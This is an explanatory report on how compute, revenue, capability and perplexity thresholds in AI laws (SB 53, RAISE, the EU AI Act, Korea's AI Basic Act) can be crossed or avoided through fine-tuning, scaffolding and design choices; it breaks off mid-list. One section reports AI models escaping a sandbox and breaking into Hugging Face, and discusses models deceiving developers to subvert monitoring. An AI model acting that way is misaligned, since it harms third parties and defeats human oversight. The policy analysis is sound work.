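# Thresholds in AI regulation when small modifications carry a model across them

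## What a regulatory threshold does, and how a small change can cross it

A regulatory threshold is a value of some measure at which legal duties begin. In AI regulation, the usual measure is the amount of computation used to train a model. Legislators in the European Union, South Korea and three US states have used it to pick out a small group of models, typically the largest, whose developers must assess dangers, publish safety documents or report accidents. A model's position relative to a threshold can change. People can keep altering a model after training, often for a small fraction of what the training cost, and some alterations make it much more capable. A developer who knows the threshold can also plan a model to fall just below it.

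### How a threshold works

To apply a threshold, someone measures a quantity, called the trigger, and checks which side of the threshold it falls on. The duties apply on only one side.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, is a fairly pure example of this mechanism. Its trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, spells out FLOP as operations per second, but that would measure a machine's speed.

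California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large" frontier developer. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for the public. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

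Lawyers call a threshold like this a bright line because officials apply it without judging the individual case. Nobody in California has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous before the duties apply. Compute suits a bright-line rule because it is "easy to count and hard to fake" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

A bright line that triggers heavy duties also creates a notch, a point where total duties or costs jump at once. An ordinary income tax bracket has no notch, since someone who earns one euro too many pays the higher rate only on that euro. Two models trained with 9.9×10^25 and 1.01×10^26 FLOP differ by 2 percent in compute. A developer with $600 million in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if the first is its largest model, but must meet all of the Act's duties if it has trained the second. Revenue also has a notch, because a company with a model above 10^26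 FLOP moves from the light duties to the heavy ones when its group's revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million.

### The thresholds on the books in December 2026

Five laws set a threshold on training compute, and two of them, in New York and Illinois, have yet to take effect. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028. Both laws copy California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word; their operative wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General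 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems such as those in Annex III. Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement* reports that the deal did not change the core duties for general-purpose models, and Rijo, writing in October, still gives 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for models with "systemic risk". South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, sets out the Act's test for large-scale AI.

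| Law and status | Line on training compute | Company size | What follows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Above 10^25 FLOP; the EU can also designate smaller models | No condition | Notification within two weeks; safety framework; risk assessment and mitigation | Rijo; CSIS |
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published framework, summaries of risk assessments | AGORA |
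| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | New York State Senate |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in New York. Large: also a disclosure statement from 2027; framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
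| South Korea AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | 10^26 or more, with two further conditions | No condition for these duties | Risk assessment and mitigation over the model's life; risk management system; results go to the science ministry | Shin & Kim |

The US has no federal counterpart. The June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to models, as CSIS notes.

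The threshold's legal effect differs from row to row. In the three American states, a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if and only if its compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. In the EU, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the model is classified automatically but the developer can try to overturn the classification with evidence. Smaller models can also be designated, so staying below the EU threshold doesn't guarantee that a model avoids classification.

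In South Korea, exceeding the compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be covered. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (Park, 2026) explains that the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. These extra conditions seem to matter a lot. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model in the world met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Yet Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put two American models well over the compute threshold, Grok 4 at 5×10^26 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 3.8×10^26. Either the government did not accept these estimates, which Park calls speculative, or the models did not meet the other conditions.

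A slight increase in compute can therefore decide a model's status in California, shift the burden of argument in Europe, and change nothing in Korea. The stakes in Korea are low for now anyway, because the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year in which it will generally impose no fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Jie.

### Lines that companies draw for themselves

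The largest developers also set thresholds on what a model can do. They test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and promise stronger safeguards if the results reach a stated level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Rijo recounts that OpenAI classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" for biology when it launched in August 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines five Critical Capability Levels. SB 53 gives such thresholds some legal force by requiring a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it defines and assesses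 them, and to comply with that framework. The developer chooses its own thresholds, but the state can penalise it for not following them.

### What people can change once training is over

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less data and compute than the original training. A developer might fine-tune a general model to make it better at medicine or programming, and someone with a copy of the model might fine-tune it to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

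Prompting means choosing the instructions and examples that a user or company gives the model with each task. It does not change the model, but asking the model to work through a problem in steps can produce a better answer than asking the question alone. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, several attempts at a task or a way to divide the work. With scaffolding, a model that can otherwise only produce text can search the web, run its own code, read the error message and try again.

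Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time it answers or carries out a task. Whoever runs the model can increase it by letting the model reason longer or by generating many candidate answers and keeping the best.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Unlike the other methods, it produces a second model, which may need far less compute than the first. New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition has no such clause.

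The effect of these changes depends on what the threshold measures. Fine-tuning adds to a model's training compute, and the three state laws count what the developer itself adds. Prompting, scaffolding and inference compute don't add to that count, even if they make the model more capable. Under a threshold on tested capability, any of these changes can affect the result, because a test score depends on the model and on the prompt, tools and compute that the testers gave it.

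### Two problems, and an error in the other direction

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 8×10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. The training compute is eight times the EU threshold, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. It is below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the model is not a frontier model there, and it also falls outside the definitions in New York, Illinois and South Korea. The developer would have to add more than 2×10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the original training compute, to bring the model over 10^26.

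Rijo reports that Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, and far fewer above 10^26.

Suppose that six months after release the developer fine-tunes the example model for software work, using 10^24 FLOP. It also connects the model to an environment where it can run code, and allows it ten times as much reasoning per task. Training compute rises only from 8×10^25 to 8.1×10^25 FLOP, still below California's line of 10^26. But the model may now be able to do things that, when it was released, only models well above 10^26 could do. The first problem, then, is that a model correctly classified as below the line can become more capable afterwards, which makes the classification out of date. Under a compute threshold, the model can pass the level of danger the line was meant to mark without crossing the legal line. Under a capability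 threshold, the model can cross the line itself, so one that fell short of the "High" level in January may reach it in July if somebody tests it again. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the person who makes the change may be a customer who has never heard of the original classification.

The second problem is that developers can plan around a threshold before training. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP, works out what the California duties would cost, and trims the run to 9.8×10^25. The model is correctly classified as below the threshold at release and may stay below it. More careful measurement would not help a regulator, because the developer is relying on an exact figure. If enough companies do the same, their models cluster just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. SB 53 blocks one similar tactic for its revenue threshold. It counts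 affiliates' revenue, so a rich company cannot escape the "large" category by moving its model into a subsidiary that earns little.

The two problems need different remedies. An outdated classification calls for reassessing the model, or for leaving enough margin below the threshold at the outset to allow for later gains. When a developer designs a model to stay under the threshold, the remedy is to reduce the benefit of doing so or to use a trigger that is harder to design around. One developer can create both problems by stopping at 9.8×10^25 and then using scaffolding and longer reasoning to recover the performance it gave up.

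Thresholds can also apply too broadly. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 9.99×10^25 FLOP and uses another 2×10^23 FLOP to fine-tune it for better Portuguese. The total is now 1.001×10^26, which makes it a frontier model in California, though the better Portuguese adds no obvious danger. A developer with modest revenue has only light duties: it must publish a web page of basic facts about the model, report incidents, and not mislead. A large developer must comply with the full framework. "Large" refers to the gross revenue of the whole corporate group, so a retail chain with a small research arm would qualify as readily as a leading AI laboratory.

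Exemptions that guard against this error can make the first problem worse. In New York, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This exempts a start-up that adds a search tool to somebody else's chatbot, but also a company whose scaffolding makes the same model much better at breaking into computer networks. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that models from such companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

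## Choosing the trigger and a way to revise it

Anyone drafting a threshold has to decide what to measure before choosing a number. Legislators and researchers have proposed training compute, training cost, the size or spending of the company, results on tests of dangerous capability and, since November 2026, how well a model predicts text. These measures differ in when someone can know the value, who outside the company can check it, how closely it tracks the danger, and how much a small change to the model alters it, and none does well on all four.

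The duties a threshold triggers determine how accurate its measure has to be. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. If crossing a threshold only obliges a company to publish a document, covering a harmless model by mistake imposes little burden, so the drafter can set the threshold low. A threshold that triggers a ban or a licence requirement needs a measure that tracks the danger much more closely.

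### Training compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made an influential case for regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what the developer has to do. They argued against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

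The case for using compute as the trigger relies partly on scaling laws. When developers train a language model with more compute, and divide it sensibly between a larger model and more data, the model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve. Many abilities, including some dangerous ones, improve as those errors fall. A compute figure therefore gives some information about a model's abilities before anyone has run it.

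Developers can also calculate training compute in advance. For a standard language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just over California's threshold.

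An outsider can calculate a similar figure from the hardware. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 8×10^18 operations per second and pass 10^26 after about 145 days. A regulator with access to the cloud provider's invoices could check the company's figure without seeing the model. CSIS notes that California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have placed obligations on compute providers as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place them only on developers.

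Heim and Koessler also considered a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model. That argument is less convincing if the developer can cheaply recover the lost capability after training.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker's main objection was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often overtake much larger ones within a year or two. For example, Hooker noted that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Falcon model with 180 billion.

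This example is less damaging to compute thresholds than it first appears. Llama 3 had about 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon, but Meta trained it on far more text (about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion), so by the formula above it used only about five times less compute. Still, a fivefold difference within a year is easily enough to move a model across a fixed threshold.

Hooker also pointed to problems with counting compute. Developers can improve a model by using more compute at inference, which a training threshold does not count. It is also unclear how to count a larger model's compute when a developer trains a smaller model on its outputs. And some dangerous models may not need much compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which introduced the 10^26 threshold in the United States, set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological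 sequence data. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the three state laws kept only the higher threshold.

Heim and Koessler agreed with Hooker that compute is an imperfect proxy and that regulators should update thresholds and combine them with other measures. They disagreed about whether the proxy is good enough for its purpose, which depends on what the threshold is for and where it is set. In a first filter, missing a model is a worse error than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary test, while a missed model gets no required test. A first filter should therefore be set well below the level at which anyone expects danger. But in October 2023 the 10^26 threshold was above every publicly known model, so it worked more like a forecast of where danger might begin.

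In a report that California published in June 2025, the state's expert advisers warned that static thresholds can miss risky small models and burden harmless large ones, according to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The alternative to one fixed number was to consider several factors, including emergent capabilities, the access a model gives, where companies deploy it and how it behaves in adversarial testing. These factors are closer to risk, but a developer cannot know most of them until the model exists, and cannot know some until customers are using it.

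### Training cost, and the company as the trigger

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* records that, from 2027, a fine-tuned version of one of these models would also have counted if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute level chosen by a state agency. Developers would have had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud compute when fine-tuning began. This would have prevented a company that owns its chips from reporting an artificially low cost.

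A cost threshold is easy to explain to a legislature, and it protects small companies almost by definition. But the price of computation changes. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, which is about 7.2×10^25 FLOP for the chips in the earlier example. If the price falls to $1, the same money buys 1.44×10^26 FLOP. A fixed dollar threshold therefore exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper, while better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for general inflation, which would have raised the threshold further. This is a problem if the concern is what a model can do, because the threshold exempts more capable models over time.

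Another approach is to classify companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. In their view, much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it secures its models, uses them internally and tests new ones. A rule that applies to the company covers all of this, whichever model is involved, and avoids arguments about whether the latest version of a model crosses a threshold.

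This is a big advantage in dealing with small modifications. Fine-tuning a model or connecting it to new tools barely changes the accounts of a company that spends billions on research. A covered company also can't escape regulation by keeping one model slightly smaller. A regulator would not have to build a new system of measurement either, because auditors already check company accounts.

The weakness of a company threshold is that it leaves out small companies, which may build something dangerous on top of a model that somebody else has released. A company's size indicates what it can afford to do, but is little guide to the risk of any one model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Farella Braun + Martel summarise, describes generic thresholds based on the developer's size as generally undesirable.

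SB 53 uses revenue to separate large frontier developers from the rest. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have only the light duties if it had not yet sold anything. A threshold on research spending would include that laboratory and exclude a retail chain with a small research arm, which could easily exceed a revenue threshold.

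Some drafters prefer to use several measures at once. A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a market valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million in yearly AI research spending, $500 million in yearly revenue from AI products, training compute above 10^26 and more than 500 employees working on AI. It adds a separate requirement about frontier capability. If meeting any one of the size measures is enough, a company would have to stay below all of them to avoid the category. Using several measures also makes the rule more complex. A term such as "AI-enabled products" could cover most modern software, and officials would have to decide which revenue counts.

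### Tested capability and prediction loss

A capability threshold measures something much closer to the regulator's concern. If that concern is help with biological weapons, testers can give the model tasks that such help would involve. Companies already do this under their own safety policies. But nobody can run the final test until the model exists. Before then, testers can examine versions saved during training and forecast the result, but the forecast may be wrong. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried, and outsiders need extensive access to check it.

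Capability is also difficult to use as the only trigger, because good tests of dangerous capability are expensive and a regulator can't demand them from everyone who trains a model. Somebody has to decide which models to test, and a company that hasn't tested its model can truthfully say it has no result above the threshold. For this reason, Heim and Koessler put a cheap measure first and an accurate one second.

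In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that falls somewhere between compute and capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

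To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a passage of text and records the probability the model gave to each token just before it appeared. The prediction loss L is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens, where p is that probability. Perplexity is e^L. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

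A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because it doesn't go out of date each time training becomes more efficient. If a laboratory finds a way to train the same model with half the computation, the model's compute figure halves but its loss stays the same. Developers can also forecast loss from smaller training runs and measure it during training. An outside tester can verify it, given access to the model's probabilities and a set of texts that the developer has never seen.

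On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the physicists who worked out the scaling laws for language models, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that relying on it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its results.

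A perplexity threshold faces strong objections because small modifications can defeat it. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and sometimes makes its predictions worse. A developer at the limit could therefore keep improving a model while its perplexity stayed the same or even rose to the unregulated side of the threshold. Scaffolding and longer reasoning during use would also leave the measurement unchanged. The developer could even raise the model's perplexity by adjusting it to spread its probabilities more widely during the test. Even without manipulation, testers would have to convert results to a common unit, such as loss per byte of text, because companies split text into tokens differently.

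Perplexity is also hard to tie to "human ability". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people predicted the next token worse than even fairly small language models. AI passed the human level on this measure long before it could do most human jobs. Anyone setting the limits would therefore need capability tests to show which perplexity corresponds to which danger.

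| Trigger | When someone can know it | Who can check it | How closely it follows risk | Effect of a small change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Anyone with data-centre or cloud records | Loosely, and less so as methods improve | Fine-tuning adds a little; tools, prompts and longer reasoning add nothing |
| Training cost | Before training, as an estimate | Auditors, from invoices | More loosely than compute, because prices change | As for compute |
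| Company revenue or research spending | After the financial year ends | Auditors and tax authorities | Loosely for a single model, better for a company's overall capacity | Almost none |
| Tested capability | After training, with forecasts during it | Testers with good access to the model | Most closely, if the tests are good | Can be large |
| Prediction loss | Forecast before training, measured during it | Testers who can see the model's probabilities | Reflects better training methods, misses many skills learned by reinforcement | Small, and sometimes in the wrong direction |

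Compute and cost are the measures that companies and regulators can know earliest, but they reflect almost none of a model's later improvements. Capability tests do reflect those improvements, but their results come late and can change from one month to the next. This is a good reason to use two stages, with compute or company spending deciding who must test and the test results deciding what happens next. The first-stage threshold then has to be low enough to include models that may become dangerous later.

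### How the compute line fared in 2026

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish also said that Anthropic had proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

Anthropic is one of the companies California's legislators most obviously had in mind. If it has trained even one model above 10^26, it is still a frontier developer. But SB 53's duties to publish transparency reports and to report incidents apply only to frontier models, so neither duty covered most of the Claude models of 2026. Anthropic publishes long safety documents with its main models anyway, so the public may have lost little in this case, but the next company with such a model may choose not to publish them.

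"Most" doesn't rule out that the strongest Claude models were above the line, in which case the threshold still covered the models that mattered most. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 3.8×10^26 FLOP to train. California's definition would include that model and exclude many newer ones, even though developers had by then found better ways to use each unit of compute.

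Someone with access to invoices and data-centre records could in principle verify how much compute a model used, but the public learned which side of the threshold these models were on because an Anthropic executive chose to disclose it. Anthropic's proposal keeps compute as the trigger and changes the threshold by a factor of ten, which would match the EU's figure. Unlike the EU's threshold, it would continue to exempt small companies.

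The year's other test of the law involved a different threshold. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI made its incident public, though no California rule required it to. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

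That reporting threshold is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four branches:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model.)
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* gives the levels that make a risk catastrophic: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
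- A frontier model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage falls outside the first three branches. Losing control of a model counts only if there is also a death or an injury. Only the deception branch could apply, and it fits badly because it concerns deception of the developer, and Hugging Face was a third party. A model that gets out of a sandbox through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone. Even if it has, someone must still show that the behaviour arose outside a test meant to provoke it and that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

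The definition of a reportable incident excluded this one because it requires injury, very large damage or a special kind of deception. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 or even 10^20 would not have changed the result, since the event would still have fallen outside all four branches of the definition.

OpenAI explained the gap somewhat differently. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, becoming the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law, Constantin writes. Some parts of SB 53 already apply to models before release, such as the requirement that large frontier developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. OpenAI's request is more useful for its definition of what to monitor, which is conduct that could get past a third party's security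 controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition covers the Hugging Face break-in and does not require an injury.

The gap fits poorly with the law's purpose. In the findings that open SB 53, legislators called timely reporting essential to keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", according to AGORA. An escape that hurts nobody is a good example of an emerging risk, and a report made only after an escape injures someone comes too late to serve as a warning.

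Governor Newsom ordered a review in September, and the resulting report came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent bodies would test and verify companies' compliance during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident and prepare verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

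The review moved towards basing coverage on the company. It recommended that heavy investment in AI research and development should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, endorsed the recommendation in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to the report. The change would address the case of a laboratory with billions in investment and nothing to sell. But if legislators change only the revenue condition and keep the 10^26 threshold, a company whose models all stay below it will remain outside the law however much it spends.

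The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators, starting in January, on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting" and shutdown authority.

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU AI Act uses compute as evidence for a classification that formally depends on capability. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

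The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The developer, which knows most about the model, therefore has to make the case. A company that used 1.2×10^25 FLOP to train a model for a narrow purpose might succeed, but one with a strong general model probably would not, even if it crossed the threshold by a fraction of a percent.

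The Commission can also designate a model below the line. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, cost, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it has access to. They also include the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

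This arrangement handles small modifications better than California's. Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, then improves it with reinforcement learning and better tools until it equals the best models available. Compute may stay below 10^25, but the Commission can still designate the model based on its benchmark results, autonomy and tools. California officials have no equivalent power over a model at 8×10^25.

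Designation works only if the Commission learns that a model below the threshold is highly capable. The developer of such a model has no duty to notify it, so the Commission depends on public benchmarks, the scientific panel and whatever companies choose to reveal. It may never learn of a strong model that a company uses only internally. Designation also takes time and is open to legal challenge. Developers lose some certainty, because they can calculate their compute before training but can't predict whether the Commission will judge their model capable enough to designate. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a law whose duties consist mainly of assessing and managing risk.

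### Ways to revise the number

A fixed compute threshold becomes less appropriate as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Their data covered 2012 to 2023, so the present rate may well be different. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a model trained two years after the legislature chose the threshold needs only an eighth of the compute to perform equally well. A law without a quick way to revise its threshold will soon miss models it was meant to cover.

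In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. This is much faster than amending the Act. The Commission can move the threshold in either direction. Companies have pressed for a higher one, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

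California considered a similar idea but dropped it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators replaced this power with an annual report to the Legislature to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

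Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology collected public comments until June 2026. In its review it must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes
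- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it
- how simple that determination is
- whether people other than the developer can verify it

The last three criteria favour compute and company accounts over tested capability, which a developer learns late, with difficulty and mostly in private. None of the five criteria directly covers how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The department can still consider this, because it must keep the definitions in line with technological developments and scientific literature, but the listed criteria favour a number that is easy to apply.

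The review also covers only the definitions of models and developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Changing that definition takes separate legislation. Even if the department had completed a perfect review before July 2026, the Hugging Face break-in would still have gone unreported under the law.

Revising the threshold also takes time, because the department can only recommend a change and the Legislature has to pass a bill. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, although legislators can make an urgent one effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. By January 2028 the threshold will be about 27 months old. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, training efficiency improves about tenfold in that time, so 10^25 FLOP would achieve roughly the performance that 10^26 achieved when Newsom signed the law. The full range of their estimate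 runs from about fourfold to fortyfold. McCandlish's figure of 10^25 looks reasonable by this calculation, but a legislature that adopts it in 2027 will need to review it again soon afterwards.

SB 1047 contained an intermediate solution. A state agency would have set the compute levels by regulation from 2027, and if it missed the deadline, the original definition would have continued to apply. Such a default prevents a gap in coverage, but it also leaves an outdated threshold in force if the agency does nothing.

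A law can avoid some of this work by defining the threshold relative to the current best models. Hooker recommended similar thresholds, which would follow the distribution of models developers are releasing. Suppose a law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. If that run used 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5×10^25 FLOP, and it rises without a vote when a larger run becomes known.

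A relative threshold can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. Suppose a model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP is above the line and can help a novice make a biological weapon. If another company then trains a model with 2×10^27 FLOP, the line rises to 2×10^26 and the law no longer covers the first model, though it can give exactly the same help as before. Society may have better defences by then, perhaps with the help of newer models, but the formula doesn't take that into account. A relative definition suits duties that concern the unknown, such as testing models with abilities nobody has seen before, but a fixed level of capability makes more sense for a known danger.

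Relative definitions also make planning harder. A developer can't be sure whether it is covered without knowing what its competitors are training, which is usually secret. This conflicts with California's aim of telling developers early whether the law applies to them. One remedy is for an agency to publish the threshold at regular intervals and keep it fixed in between.

A new Californian bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a relative definition with frequent revision. Proposed by Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, it would cap the share of computation that the largest laboratories could put into recursive self-improvement. The bill applies to the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).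 Quarterly changes could keep pace with the technology much better than an annual report followed by a bill. But the office would need current, reliable information from inside the laboratories to rank them, and the sixth-ranked company would have a strong reason to stay out of the top five.

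## Estimating how far cheap modifications can move a model

Fine-tuning, scaffolding and longer reasoning can make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Researchers measure this effect by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this measure the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate it in four steps:

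1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the modification.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the modification.
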